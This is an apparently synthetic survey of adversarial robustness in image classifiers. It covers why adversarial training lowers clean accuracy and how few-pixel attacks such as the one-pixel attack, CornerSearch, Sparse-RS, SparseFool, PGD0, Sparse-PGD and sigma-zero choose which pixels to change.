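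*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called AdvXL. The largest AdvXL network has about a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images, using about 15 times the computation of the previous best model. It has higher clean and robust accuracy than the MeanSparse network. Several causes still contribute to its gap of 7.1 points, and separating them would require an ordinary ViT-g/14 trained on the same images.

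Within *VanillaBench*, more robust models also tend to have higher clean accuracy. The ten most robust models in each track have a higher mean clean accuracy than the track as a whole, for example 93.65% against 87.49% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ and 77.94% against 73.12% on ImageNet. Better training methods, larger networks and more data can improve both robustness and clean accuracy. But the ten most robust models are still 5.7 to 21.2 points less accurate on average than the best ordinary models.

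### An older comparison of ordinary models

By contrast, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. Each halving of the error rate went with roughly the same drop in the average size of the image changes that fooled the model. Architecture mattered more to robustness than network size did.

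*VanillaBench* compares 18 models of different designs and doesn't measure how much accuracy any of them would lose through adversarial training. It therefore doesn't test whether robustness reduces accuracy, although people sometimes cite this result as evidence that it does. The differences in robustness between the models are also small by the standards of adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet50 has about 0.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, so a somewhat more robust ordinary model could still fail almost completely at the usual budget of 4/255.

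### When the robust model makes fewer errors

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Take the MeanSparse model for CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary model, with 99.5% clean accuracy and an assumed 0% under attack. If a share q of the inputs is under attack, the error rates in percent are

robust model: 6.4(1 − q) + 24.72q
ordinary model: 0.5(1 − q) + 100q.

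| Share of inputs attacked | Robust model's errors | Ordinary model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 10.1% | 20.4% |

The two are equal when

q = G / (G + R),

where G is the ordinary model's lead in clean accuracy and R is the robust model's lead under attack. Here that is 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%. If attackers target fewer inputs than that, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall. With the ViT-L/2 model, the break-even point falls to 4.8%. For an average ImageNet model from *VanillaBench*, it is about 15% against a matched reference and 28% against CoCa, again assuming that the ordinary model gets nothing right under attack.

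Few systems face attacks on 7% of their inputs, but the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. An attacker will usually choose mistakes that do more damage. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even share drops from 7.3% to about 0.8%.

The 0% figure also assumes an attacker who can compute the ordinary model's gradients. The ordinary model may do better against weaker attackers. If it kept 50% accuracy under attack and the robust model still kept 75.28%, the break-even share would rise to about 19%. Perturbations larger than 8/255 would also raise the break-even share, because they would lower the robust model's accuracy and shrink its lead under attack.

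## Why clean accuracy falls and how the loss can be reduced

Adversarially trained networks have clean accuracy roughly 4 to 14 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same architecture. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. No training method can avoid it if accuracy and robustness are incompatible for the images being classified, but the loss can be reduced if it comes from too little data or a poor training method, and some experiments have already reduced it.

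### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

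A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all d of them has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, η is about 0.054. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or about 0.11, can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the opposite label, so the sign of their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of this size is far too small to flip the sign of x₁.

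Suppose p = 0.95 and a classifier has 99% clean accuracy. The reliable feature x₁ is wrong on 5% of inputs, but the classifier is wrong on only 1%. Even if all its mistakes fall within that 5%, it must get four-fifths of those inputs right by following the weak features instead of x₁. The attack makes every input with a correct x₁ look like an input of the opposite label with an incorrect x₁. The classifier still follows the weak features on at least four-fifths of these inputs, but they now lead it to the wrong label. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

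For the general bound, let α be the classifier's error rate when x₁ is right and β its error rate when x₁ is wrong. Then

clean error = pα + (1 − p)β
accuracy under attack = (1 − p)α + pβ.

Since p is at least ½, the second quantity is at most p/(1 − p) times the first. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has clean and robust accuracy of 95%. More data can't raise the bound, because the bound applies to every classifier.

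*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) gives a more general formula for balanced labels and predictions. If A is clean accuracy and A\* is the share of predictions that a perturbation leaves unchanged, robust accuracy is A·A\* + (1 − A)(1 − A\*). Higher clean accuracy then lowers robust accuracy whenever the perturbation flips more than half of the predictions. But the second term counts as correct the wrong predictions that the perturbation fixes. A real attacker would leave those images unchanged, so the formula suits fixed disturbances such as noise better than deliberate attacks.

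### Non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for weak but useful features in real datasets in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

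In one experiment, researchers picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

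Some of this accuracy could come from the changes making the picture look slightly more like the target class. A second version rules that out by choosing targets with a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, is labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs cats and do badly on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images so that they matched the originals mainly in the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with considerable robustness. One simple explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that adversarial training reduces a network's use of non-robust features, so the network loses the accuracy they provided.

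Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found such features in CIFAR-10 without using attacks. Removing the 512 directions in which the images vary most left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on what remained reached about 85% test accuracy. When they added back the 16 strongest directions, ordinary training reached 86%, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Robust training did poorly because the strong directions carried too little information to classify new images, and small perturbations could too easily change the weak ones.

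Some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. Fixing a bug need not reduce accuracy, since the network loses nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem in which ordinary training learns a non-robust feature even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. So even where non-robust features explain a loss of accuracy, the loss may be avoidable.

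### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the loss is avoidable in principle. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes).

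| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also robust to any change smaller than r. It can do this by giving each image the label of the nearest class. An attacker who moves a cat picture by less than r leaves it within r of the original and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255.

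But this classifier needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, and a trainer has only a limited sample. A new cat picture may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it, so a classifier that measured distances only to those images would mislabel it even without an attack.

The measured distances also can't rule out the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Yang and colleagues point out that its classes overlap, unlike those in their datasets, but a sample from it would pass the same distance test. With 3,072 weak features, even the closest pair among 50,000 examples would typically be more than 3 apart, compared with an attack budget of 0.11. The points are far apart because there are so many features, but the attack still works because it moves a point to where the other class is just as likely. Wide gaps between sampled images therefore make an accurate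 and robust classifier plausible, but don't prove that one exists for new images.

Yang and colleagues' training results show more about what goes wrong in practice. They trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with ten steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
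|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The robust networks classify the training images almost perfectly, with and without an attack, so they are large enough to be both accurate and robust on those images. They do not perform as well on new images.

Better generalisation can therefore improve both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 84.5% to 84.7% and its robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. On SVHN, TRADES with β = 3 gained over two points of clean accuracy and eight of robust accuracy. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

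### Too little data

Adding correctly labelled examples to the training data can make a network less accurate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how this can happen even in a linear model. A numerical version of their example follows.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learning method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). The weight of 0 is wrong for x₁ but correct for x₂. Now add the correct example (1, 1, 0) with y = 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The weight on x₁ has improved, but the weight on x₂ is now wrong. If x₁ has variance 1 in new data and x₂ has variance 10 (both with mean 0 and uncorrelated), the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

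Attacked training images can act like the second example. Their labels are correct, but fitting them can disturb the network's predictions in directions that matter more for ordinary images. With enough varied examples, only the true weights fit them all, and the problem disappears.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrows as the number of labelled images grows. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were very few images, especially on MNIST, and began to hurt it when there were more. Both findings can be right if the gap first widens and then narrows. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof of this pattern for simple data and small perturbation budgets.

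The amount of data needed could still be impractical. Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which the label is an arbitrary function of many ±1 features, and one extra, tiny feature also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can rely on the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function case by case. With 22 of the ±1 features, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method has to guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy stays below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

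Real images are less extreme, but the amount of data still matters a lot. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised provable robust accuracy by about five points, while more computation helped much less. The same architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% provable robust accuracy, depending on the loss function, so the design wasn't what limited either one.

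### Unlabelled and generated images

Extra images don't need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large set of new images. A second network then trains on both the original and the new images, with an ordinary and an adversarial loss. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never increases the ordinary error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using a WideResNet-28-10 and 20-step attacks at 8/255.

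| Training | Clean, labelled images only | Clean, with unlabelled images | Robust, labelled images only | Robust, with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, both accuracies improve by a wide margin for PGD and TRADES. The ordinary network also improves, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same data. On that basis, the clean-accuracy gap for PGD training falls from 7.9 to 4.6 points.

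Generated images can serve the same purpose. Prach and Lampert found that the steady gains from more data continued when they added images from a generative model. The ViT-L/2 networks from the previous section also trained mostly on generated images, although their size and architecture probably contribute to their high accuracy too.

### The same task with different pixel values

Equally difficult tasks can differ in how robust a classifier can be. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, compare two rules for labelling random images with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One rule checks whether a single value is above ½, and the other whether the average of all values is. A reversible rearrangement of the images turns one problem into the other, and a classifier can get 100% clean accuracy on both. But with 3,072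 values and a budget of 8/255, their formulas imply that an attacker can fool the perfect classifier on about 6% of images under the first rule and at least 92% under the second.

Ding and colleagues found a similar effect with real digits when they rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, which barely changes how the digits look. A provable training method then reached 97% robust accuracy, compared with about 62% on the original images. Rounding probably helps because a network can undo any change smaller than 0.5 by rounding again.

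They also smoothed MNIST digits and pushed CIFAR-10 colours towards the extremes, retraining the networks each time. Clean accuracy after ordinary training stayed about the same, but robust accuracy after adversarial training changed considerably. The accuracy lost in gaining robustness on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the loss on another, even if people would find the two datasets equally easy.

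### How much of image space each class fills

A more recent account, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), estimates the dimension of the region containing all the images that a network would confidently assign to a class, including ones that look like noise. The dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which those images vary. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class's region has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of one class have about 10. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog is probably close to it.

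Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, but the regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. The measurement has two problems. Salvatore and colleagues found points in each region by changing random noise until the network was more than 90% confident. A tiny change is enough for an ordinary network, so the resulting pictures remain almost random and vary in nearly every direction. High dimension may therefore be another sign of short distances instead of their cause. Robust networks are also less confident, at 60% to 70% on typical images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold selects a more unusual part of their regions.

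The account also doesn't explain why clean accuracy falls. Real images fill so little of the space that each region could, in principle, lose most of its volume without the network mislabelling any real image.

### Methods that exchange one accuracy for the other

A method reduces the trade-off only if it raises clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other. Many popular adjustments don't do this. The table gives three examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first comes from Tsipras and colleagues, and the other two come from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026).

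| Change in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Use unaltered images for half of each batch | 79.6% → 84.7% | 41.9% → 37.6% |
| Vary the budget instead of always using 8/255 | 84.1% → 87.6% | 43.1% → 39.2% |
| Lower the TRADES weight from 2 to 0.2 | 81.9% → 91.5% | 41.5% → 3.3% |

The first two adjustments trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy roughly one to one. The third is a poor trade at this budget because it loses 38 points of robust accuracy to gain fewer than 10 points of clean accuracy.

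### Avoiding unnecessary margins

Adversarial training can also move the boundary further from some images than necessary, which reduces accuracy on images on the other side. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) call this an excessive margin in *Helper-based Adversarial Training*. Their method doubles the adversarial change to an image and labels the result with an ordinary network's prediction for the attacked image. These extra examples discourage the boundary from moving too far. With additional training images, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way reached 91.47% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.83% under AutoAttack. In the earlier table, TRADES with unlabelled images reached 89.7% and 63.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because TRADES used a slightly smaller network and was tested against a weaker attack, but the helper-based method seems to improve clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

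*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies images that don't need a full-strength attack during training. These are CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget, or 0.8/255. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected the network's robustness, and the right amount of weakening improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images seriously reduced robustness. The small effect on the first group makes sense because increasing an image's adversarial distance from 0.5/255 to 3/255 doesn't improve robust accuracy if the image still fails at 8/255.

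Their training method uses a smaller, fixed budget for these borderline images. It also makes two randomly altered versions of each image, attacks both and blends the results. It trains the network so that its prediction for the blended image matches the same blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack. This encourages predictions to change gradually as the image changes. Wang and colleagues report higher clean and robust accuracy than four standard training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

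### Combining an ordinary and a robust network

If ordinary and robust networks rely on different features, combining them may work better than using one network alone. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. Even if an attack makes the ordinary network assign a probability of 1 to a wrong label, the average still favors the right label as long as the robust network gives it a probability more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, higher than any other label's. On an unaltered image where the robust network has low confidence, the ordinary network usually determines the result.

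This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. *MixedNUTS* increases this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's logits before averaging. It needs no further training, but every prediction requires running both networks. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 75.22% to 83.08%, while robust accuracy fell from 42.67% to 41.80%. That is about nine points of clean accuracy gained for each point of robust accuracy lost, a much better ratio than for the adjustments in the previous table.

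### One network for a range of budgets

Hou and Liu instead give a single network the budget as an extra input. An added component, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%, uses the budget to rescale the values inside the network. Training covers budgets from 0 to 8/255, with extra emphasis on unaltered images. The table compares this network with a separate network for each purpose, using 20-step PGD at 8/255.

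| Dataset and network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, trained at 8/255 | Clean, adjustable | Robust, trained at 8/255 | Robust, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 55.6% | 70.7% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 36.8% | 34.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 69.8% | 59.8% | 68.5% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

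On the CIFAR datasets, the adjustable network's apparent improvement in both clean and robust accuracy combines results from two settings, with an input of 0 for unaltered images and 8/255 for attacked ones. In practice, a user has to choose the setting without knowing whether the image has been altered. At 0 the network would probably be easy to attack, and at 8/255 its clean accuracy would probably be well below 93.9%. The method mainly replaces several networks with one and lets the user choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training. It is also less reliable on harder data, since the larger Tiny-ImageNet network has almost 18 points less robust accuracy than one trained only at 8/255.

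## How few-pixel attacks choose pixels and values

A few-pixel attack with a budget of k pixels must choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. Small steps along a gradient are poorly suited to choosing the pixels.

### Why counting pixels is different

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five. At a million classifications per second, testing one colouring of every set would take 28 days. Testing every combination of black and white would require 32 colourings per set and take about two and a half years for a single image.

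The pixel count also has no useful slope. For each pixel, it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the pixel changes and stays at 1 however much its value changes. Averaging two allowed changes can also exceed the limit. If the limit is one pixel, an attacker may blacken pixel A or pixel B, but the average of those two images has two altered pixels. The set of allowed changes therefore isn't convex, and *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives this as the reason ordinary PGD does badly here.

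For a linear classifier the problem is still easy. The attacker works out the most that each pixel can lower the score, sorts the pixels by that amount, and changes them in order until the label flips. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel can depend on the others. Suppose two pixels are both black (0) and the margin is

1 − 3 · max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0).

Turning only one of the pixels white leaves the margin at 1, but turning both white lowers it to −2. The gradient at the black picture is zero, so neither the gradient nor testing single pixels reveals that this pair works. Minimising the number of changed pixels is NP-hard in general (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018, *SparseFool*), so practical attacks use approximations.

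The main attacks differ in whether they fix the budget or try to minimise it, what information they need from the network, and what unit they use to count changes.

| Attack | Budget | Needs | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack (2017) | Fixed | Probabilities | Pixels |
| SparseFool (2018) | Minimised | Gradients | Channel values |
| CornerSearch (2019) | Minimised | Logits | Pixels |
| PGD₀ (2019) | Fixed | Gradients | Pixels |
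| Sparse-RS (2020) | Fixed | Logits | Pixels or channel values |
| Sparse-PGD (2024) | Fixed | Gradients | Pixels |
| σ-zero (2024) | Minimised | Gradients | Channel values |
| ATOS (2025) | Minimised | Gradients | Channel values, pixels or patches |
| Gradient-guided Random Search (2026) | Fixed | Gradients | Pixels |

### The one-pixel attack: differential evolution

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. A candidate for a one-pixel attack is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. A candidate for a five-pixel attack has 25 numbers. The search goes like this:

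1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. For each candidate, the parent, pick three candidates a, b and c at random and compute a child, a + 0.5(b − c).
3. Run the network on the picture with the child's change. If the child scores better than its own parent, it takes the parent's place.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 100 times, stopping early if the attack has clearly succeeded.

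If a, b and c have horizontal positions 10, 14 and 6, the child's position is 10 + 0.5 × (14 − 6) = 14. (The paper prints a plus sign between b and c, but the usual formula has a minus. With a plus, the average position would double each round and soon leave the image.) Each child competes only with its own parent, which helps keep the population varied.

On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues scored each candidate by the probability the classifier gave to one chosen wrong label. They ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong label, and counted the image as fooled if any search succeeded. On ImageNet, they instead searched for changes that lowered the probability of the correct label. The attacker needs only these probabilities, so the method also works on classifiers that have no gradient.

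The search can take up to 40,400 runs of the network for one target label. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists slow convergence and heavy computation as the method's limitations. One likely reason is that the loss has only weak structure as a function of a single pixel's position and colour, as *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes. Combining the coordinates of two good pixels is therefore unlikely to give another good pixel.

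The search gets harder as the attack is allowed to change more pixels. Modas and colleagues raised the pixel limit one at a time until the attack succeeded. On MNIST this took 310 seconds per image, and the attack typically changed more than five times as many pixels as SparseFool did. On CIFAR-10, where changing very few pixels was enough, it found smaller changes than SparseFool.

### CornerSearch: testing every pixel first

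Restricting each of the three colour channels to 0 or 1 makes the search much smaller, because each pixel then has only eight possible colours. A CIFAR-10 image has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 one-pixel changes under this restriction, compared with about 17 billion when every 8-bit colour is allowed. For a linear classifier, the restriction does not weaken the attack, because the best value for each channel is always at one end of its range. In a neural network, an intermediate colour may occasionally work when none of the eight does.

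Croce and Hein (2019) built CornerSearch on this idea in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. The attack first tries all the one-pixel corner changes and stops if any flips the label. Otherwise, it ranks the changes separately for each wrong label r, by the logit of r minus the logit of the original label. It also makes one ranking that uses the highest wrong logit in place of the logit of r.

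The attack then combines changes from the top N of each ranking. It tries random pairs, then random triples, and so on up to a maximum. The change in place i has the probability

(2N − 2i + 1) / N²

of being drawn. With N = 100, the top change has a probability of about 2% and the last one 0.01%. The combinations don't depend on one another, so the network can process them in large batches, and an unlucky early choice can't trap the search.

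CornerSearch uses logits but no gradients. It evaluates each pixel alone, which is a weakness. In the example with two black pixels, both changes would rank poorly, so the attack would probably never combine them. The first stage also takes a lot of computation on large images, since an ImageNet picture requires 401,408 runs of the network before the attack tries any pair.

### Sparse-RS: random swaps that must improve the loss

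*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) skips the first stage. The attack starts with k random pixels and gives each a random corner colour. At every step it swaps some of these pixels for new ones, also with random corner colours, and runs the network once. It keeps the new set only if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels over time, moving from large changes to small corrections.

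Keeping partial progress makes an enormous difference. Take a linear classifier with 1,024 pixels that are each either 0 or 1, and suppose the attacker wants five pixels that are all among the 50 most useful. A random set of five meets this condition about once in 4.4 million tries. If the attack instead swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, a formula that Croce and colleagues prove gives an average of

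(d − k) · k · Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1,

where d is the number of pixels and m the number of useful ones. With d = 1,024, k = 5 and m = 50, this is about 247 queries. Measuring the effect of every pixel separately would take about 1,024.

To count channel values instead of pixels, Sparse-RS treats a colour image as a grey one with three times as many pixels. Croce and colleagues stress that pixel budgets and channel-value budgets are different tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

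The attack ignores gradients even when available, so misleading gradients do not affect it. But it chooses new pixels at random and has only a one-in-eight chance of giving each one the best corner colour. It can also get stuck when no swap it tries improves the margin, even though a larger rearrangement would.

### SparseFool: replacing the count with ℓ1

SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, minimises the total ℓ1 change instead of the number of changed values, because the smallest ℓ1 changes tend to involve few values. It first runs DeepFool in ℓ2 to find a point on the decision boundary near the image. It then approximates the boundary around that point with a flat surface, whose slope for each channel value comes from the network's gradients. The attack picks the value with the steepest slope and moves it as far as necessary to reach the surface. If the value hits 0 or 1 first, the attack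 leaves it there and continues with the next steepest. Real boundaries are curved, so the network may still classify the changed image correctly, in which case the attack repeats the procedure from that image.

An earlier ℓ1 version of DeepFool did not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. It fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but its success rate fell to 13% when Modas and colleagues clipped the altered pixels to that range.

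The smallest ℓ1 change doesn't always have the fewest pixels. Suppose the score is 5x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and the picture is (0.2, 1), so the attacker has to lower the score by 3. SparseFool starts with x₁, which has the larger weight but can fall by only 0.2. That lowers the score by 1, so the attack must also lower x₂ by 0.5. Lowering x₂ alone by 0.75 would have been enough. SparseFool's change has the smaller ℓ1 size, 0.7 compared with 0.75, but it alters two pixels instead of one.

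SparseFool aims beyond the estimated boundary by an amount controlled by a setting λ, which is at least 1. Larger values flip the label more reliably and in fewer rounds but change more of the image. The attack has no fixed limit on how many pixels it changes, and Zhong and Liu report that keeping only k of the changed pixels afterwards makes it much weaker.

### PGD with projection onto k pixels

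Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to limit the number of changed pixels, in an attack now known as PGD₀. Each step moves all the pixels along the gradient, then replaces the result with the nearest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

This projection is exact and quick to compute. The attack first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. For each pixel, it then calculates how much larger the squared distance to the moved picture would be with the pixel's original colour than with its clipped colour. It keeps the clipped colours of the k pixels where this difference is largest and restores the rest.

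For example, suppose three grey pixels start at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and a gradient step moves them to 0.9, 1.5 and 0.4. Clipping lowers the second to 1. The differences are 0.4² = 0.16 for the first pixel, 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.11 for the second and 0.2² = 0.04 for the third. With k = 1, the attack keeps only the change to the first pixel, although the gradient step moved the second further, because most of the second pixel's move was outside the valid range.

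The projection can also keep the attack on a poor early choice of pixels. It returns every unselected pixel to its original colour, while the selected ones keep the change they have built up over many steps. To replace one of them, a new pixel has to change more in a single step than the selected pixel has in total. Zhong and Liu found that the attack often gets stuck this way.

### Sparse-PGD: separate variables for place and colour

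Zhong and Liu's attack chooses pixels and colours separately. It stores a colour change and a score for every pixel in the image. The k pixels with the highest scores form the mask, and only their colour changes are applied. At each step, the attack updates the colour changes using the sign of the gradient, as in ℓ∞ PGD. It raises a pixel's score if, according to the gradient, applying the pixel's stored colour change would increase the loss.

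The loss depends only on the pixels in the mask, so its true gradient updates only their colours. The other pixels keep their random starting colours, so a useful pixel may look useless. A second version of the attack therefore ignores the mask when it updates the colours, which improves the colours of all pixels. The first version is better at refining a good set of pixels, and the second is better at finding new ones.

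The scores don't entirely solve the problem of small steps. If k = 2 and the scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, raising the third to 1.45 doesn't change the image. When the mask has stayed the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even if the loss gets worse, so it depends on the gradient being right. Zhong and Liu combine it with Sparse-RS, which doesn't depend on the gradient, in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. The ensemble runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each, and tries each later attack only on images where the earlier ones failed. It leaves out AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes and logit-ratio loss, which didn't help with pixel budgets.

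### σ-zero: a smooth substitute for the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a function that has a slope. For changes δ₁ to δ_d, it is

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.01 adds 0.09 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 1 adds 0.999. Large changes therefore count as almost one each, and small ones count for less.

The attack adds this sum, divided by d, to a loss that is at least 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. While the label is correct, the gradient mainly moves the image towards misclassification. Once it is wrong, the gradient only reduces the smooth count. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner penalty, this method doesn't need to search for a constant for each image.

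When Cinà and colleagues used the smooth count alone, the attack changed every value in the image slightly. They therefore set all changes smaller than a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the network mislabels the image, and falls while the label is correct, much as the radius in DDN shrinks and grows. The attack returns the successful change with the fewest altered values.

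Because σ-zero counts channel values, a change to 30 of them could involve anywhere from 10 to 30 pixels, and nothing in its objective favors 10. It can therefore change very few channel values and still do poorly under a pixel budget. It also relies on gradients throughout, so it has no safeguard where gradients are misleading.

### When the gradient can be trusted

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack from November 2026, is meant to replace the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble with a single method. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces GRS, treats every few-pixel attack as a way of proposing changes plus a rule for accepting them. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and accepts only improvements. Each does badly on some networks where the other does well, so the ensemble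 needs both.

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a few-pixel attack can change a pixel by as much as its full range. If λ limits how fast the gradient can vary with a pixel's values, and the pixel has C channels, the change in margin predicted from the gradient can be wrong by up to λC/2 for a full-range change. With three channels and λ = 0.2, the error can reach 0.3, so a predicted fall in the margin guarantees a real fall only if it is larger than 0.3.

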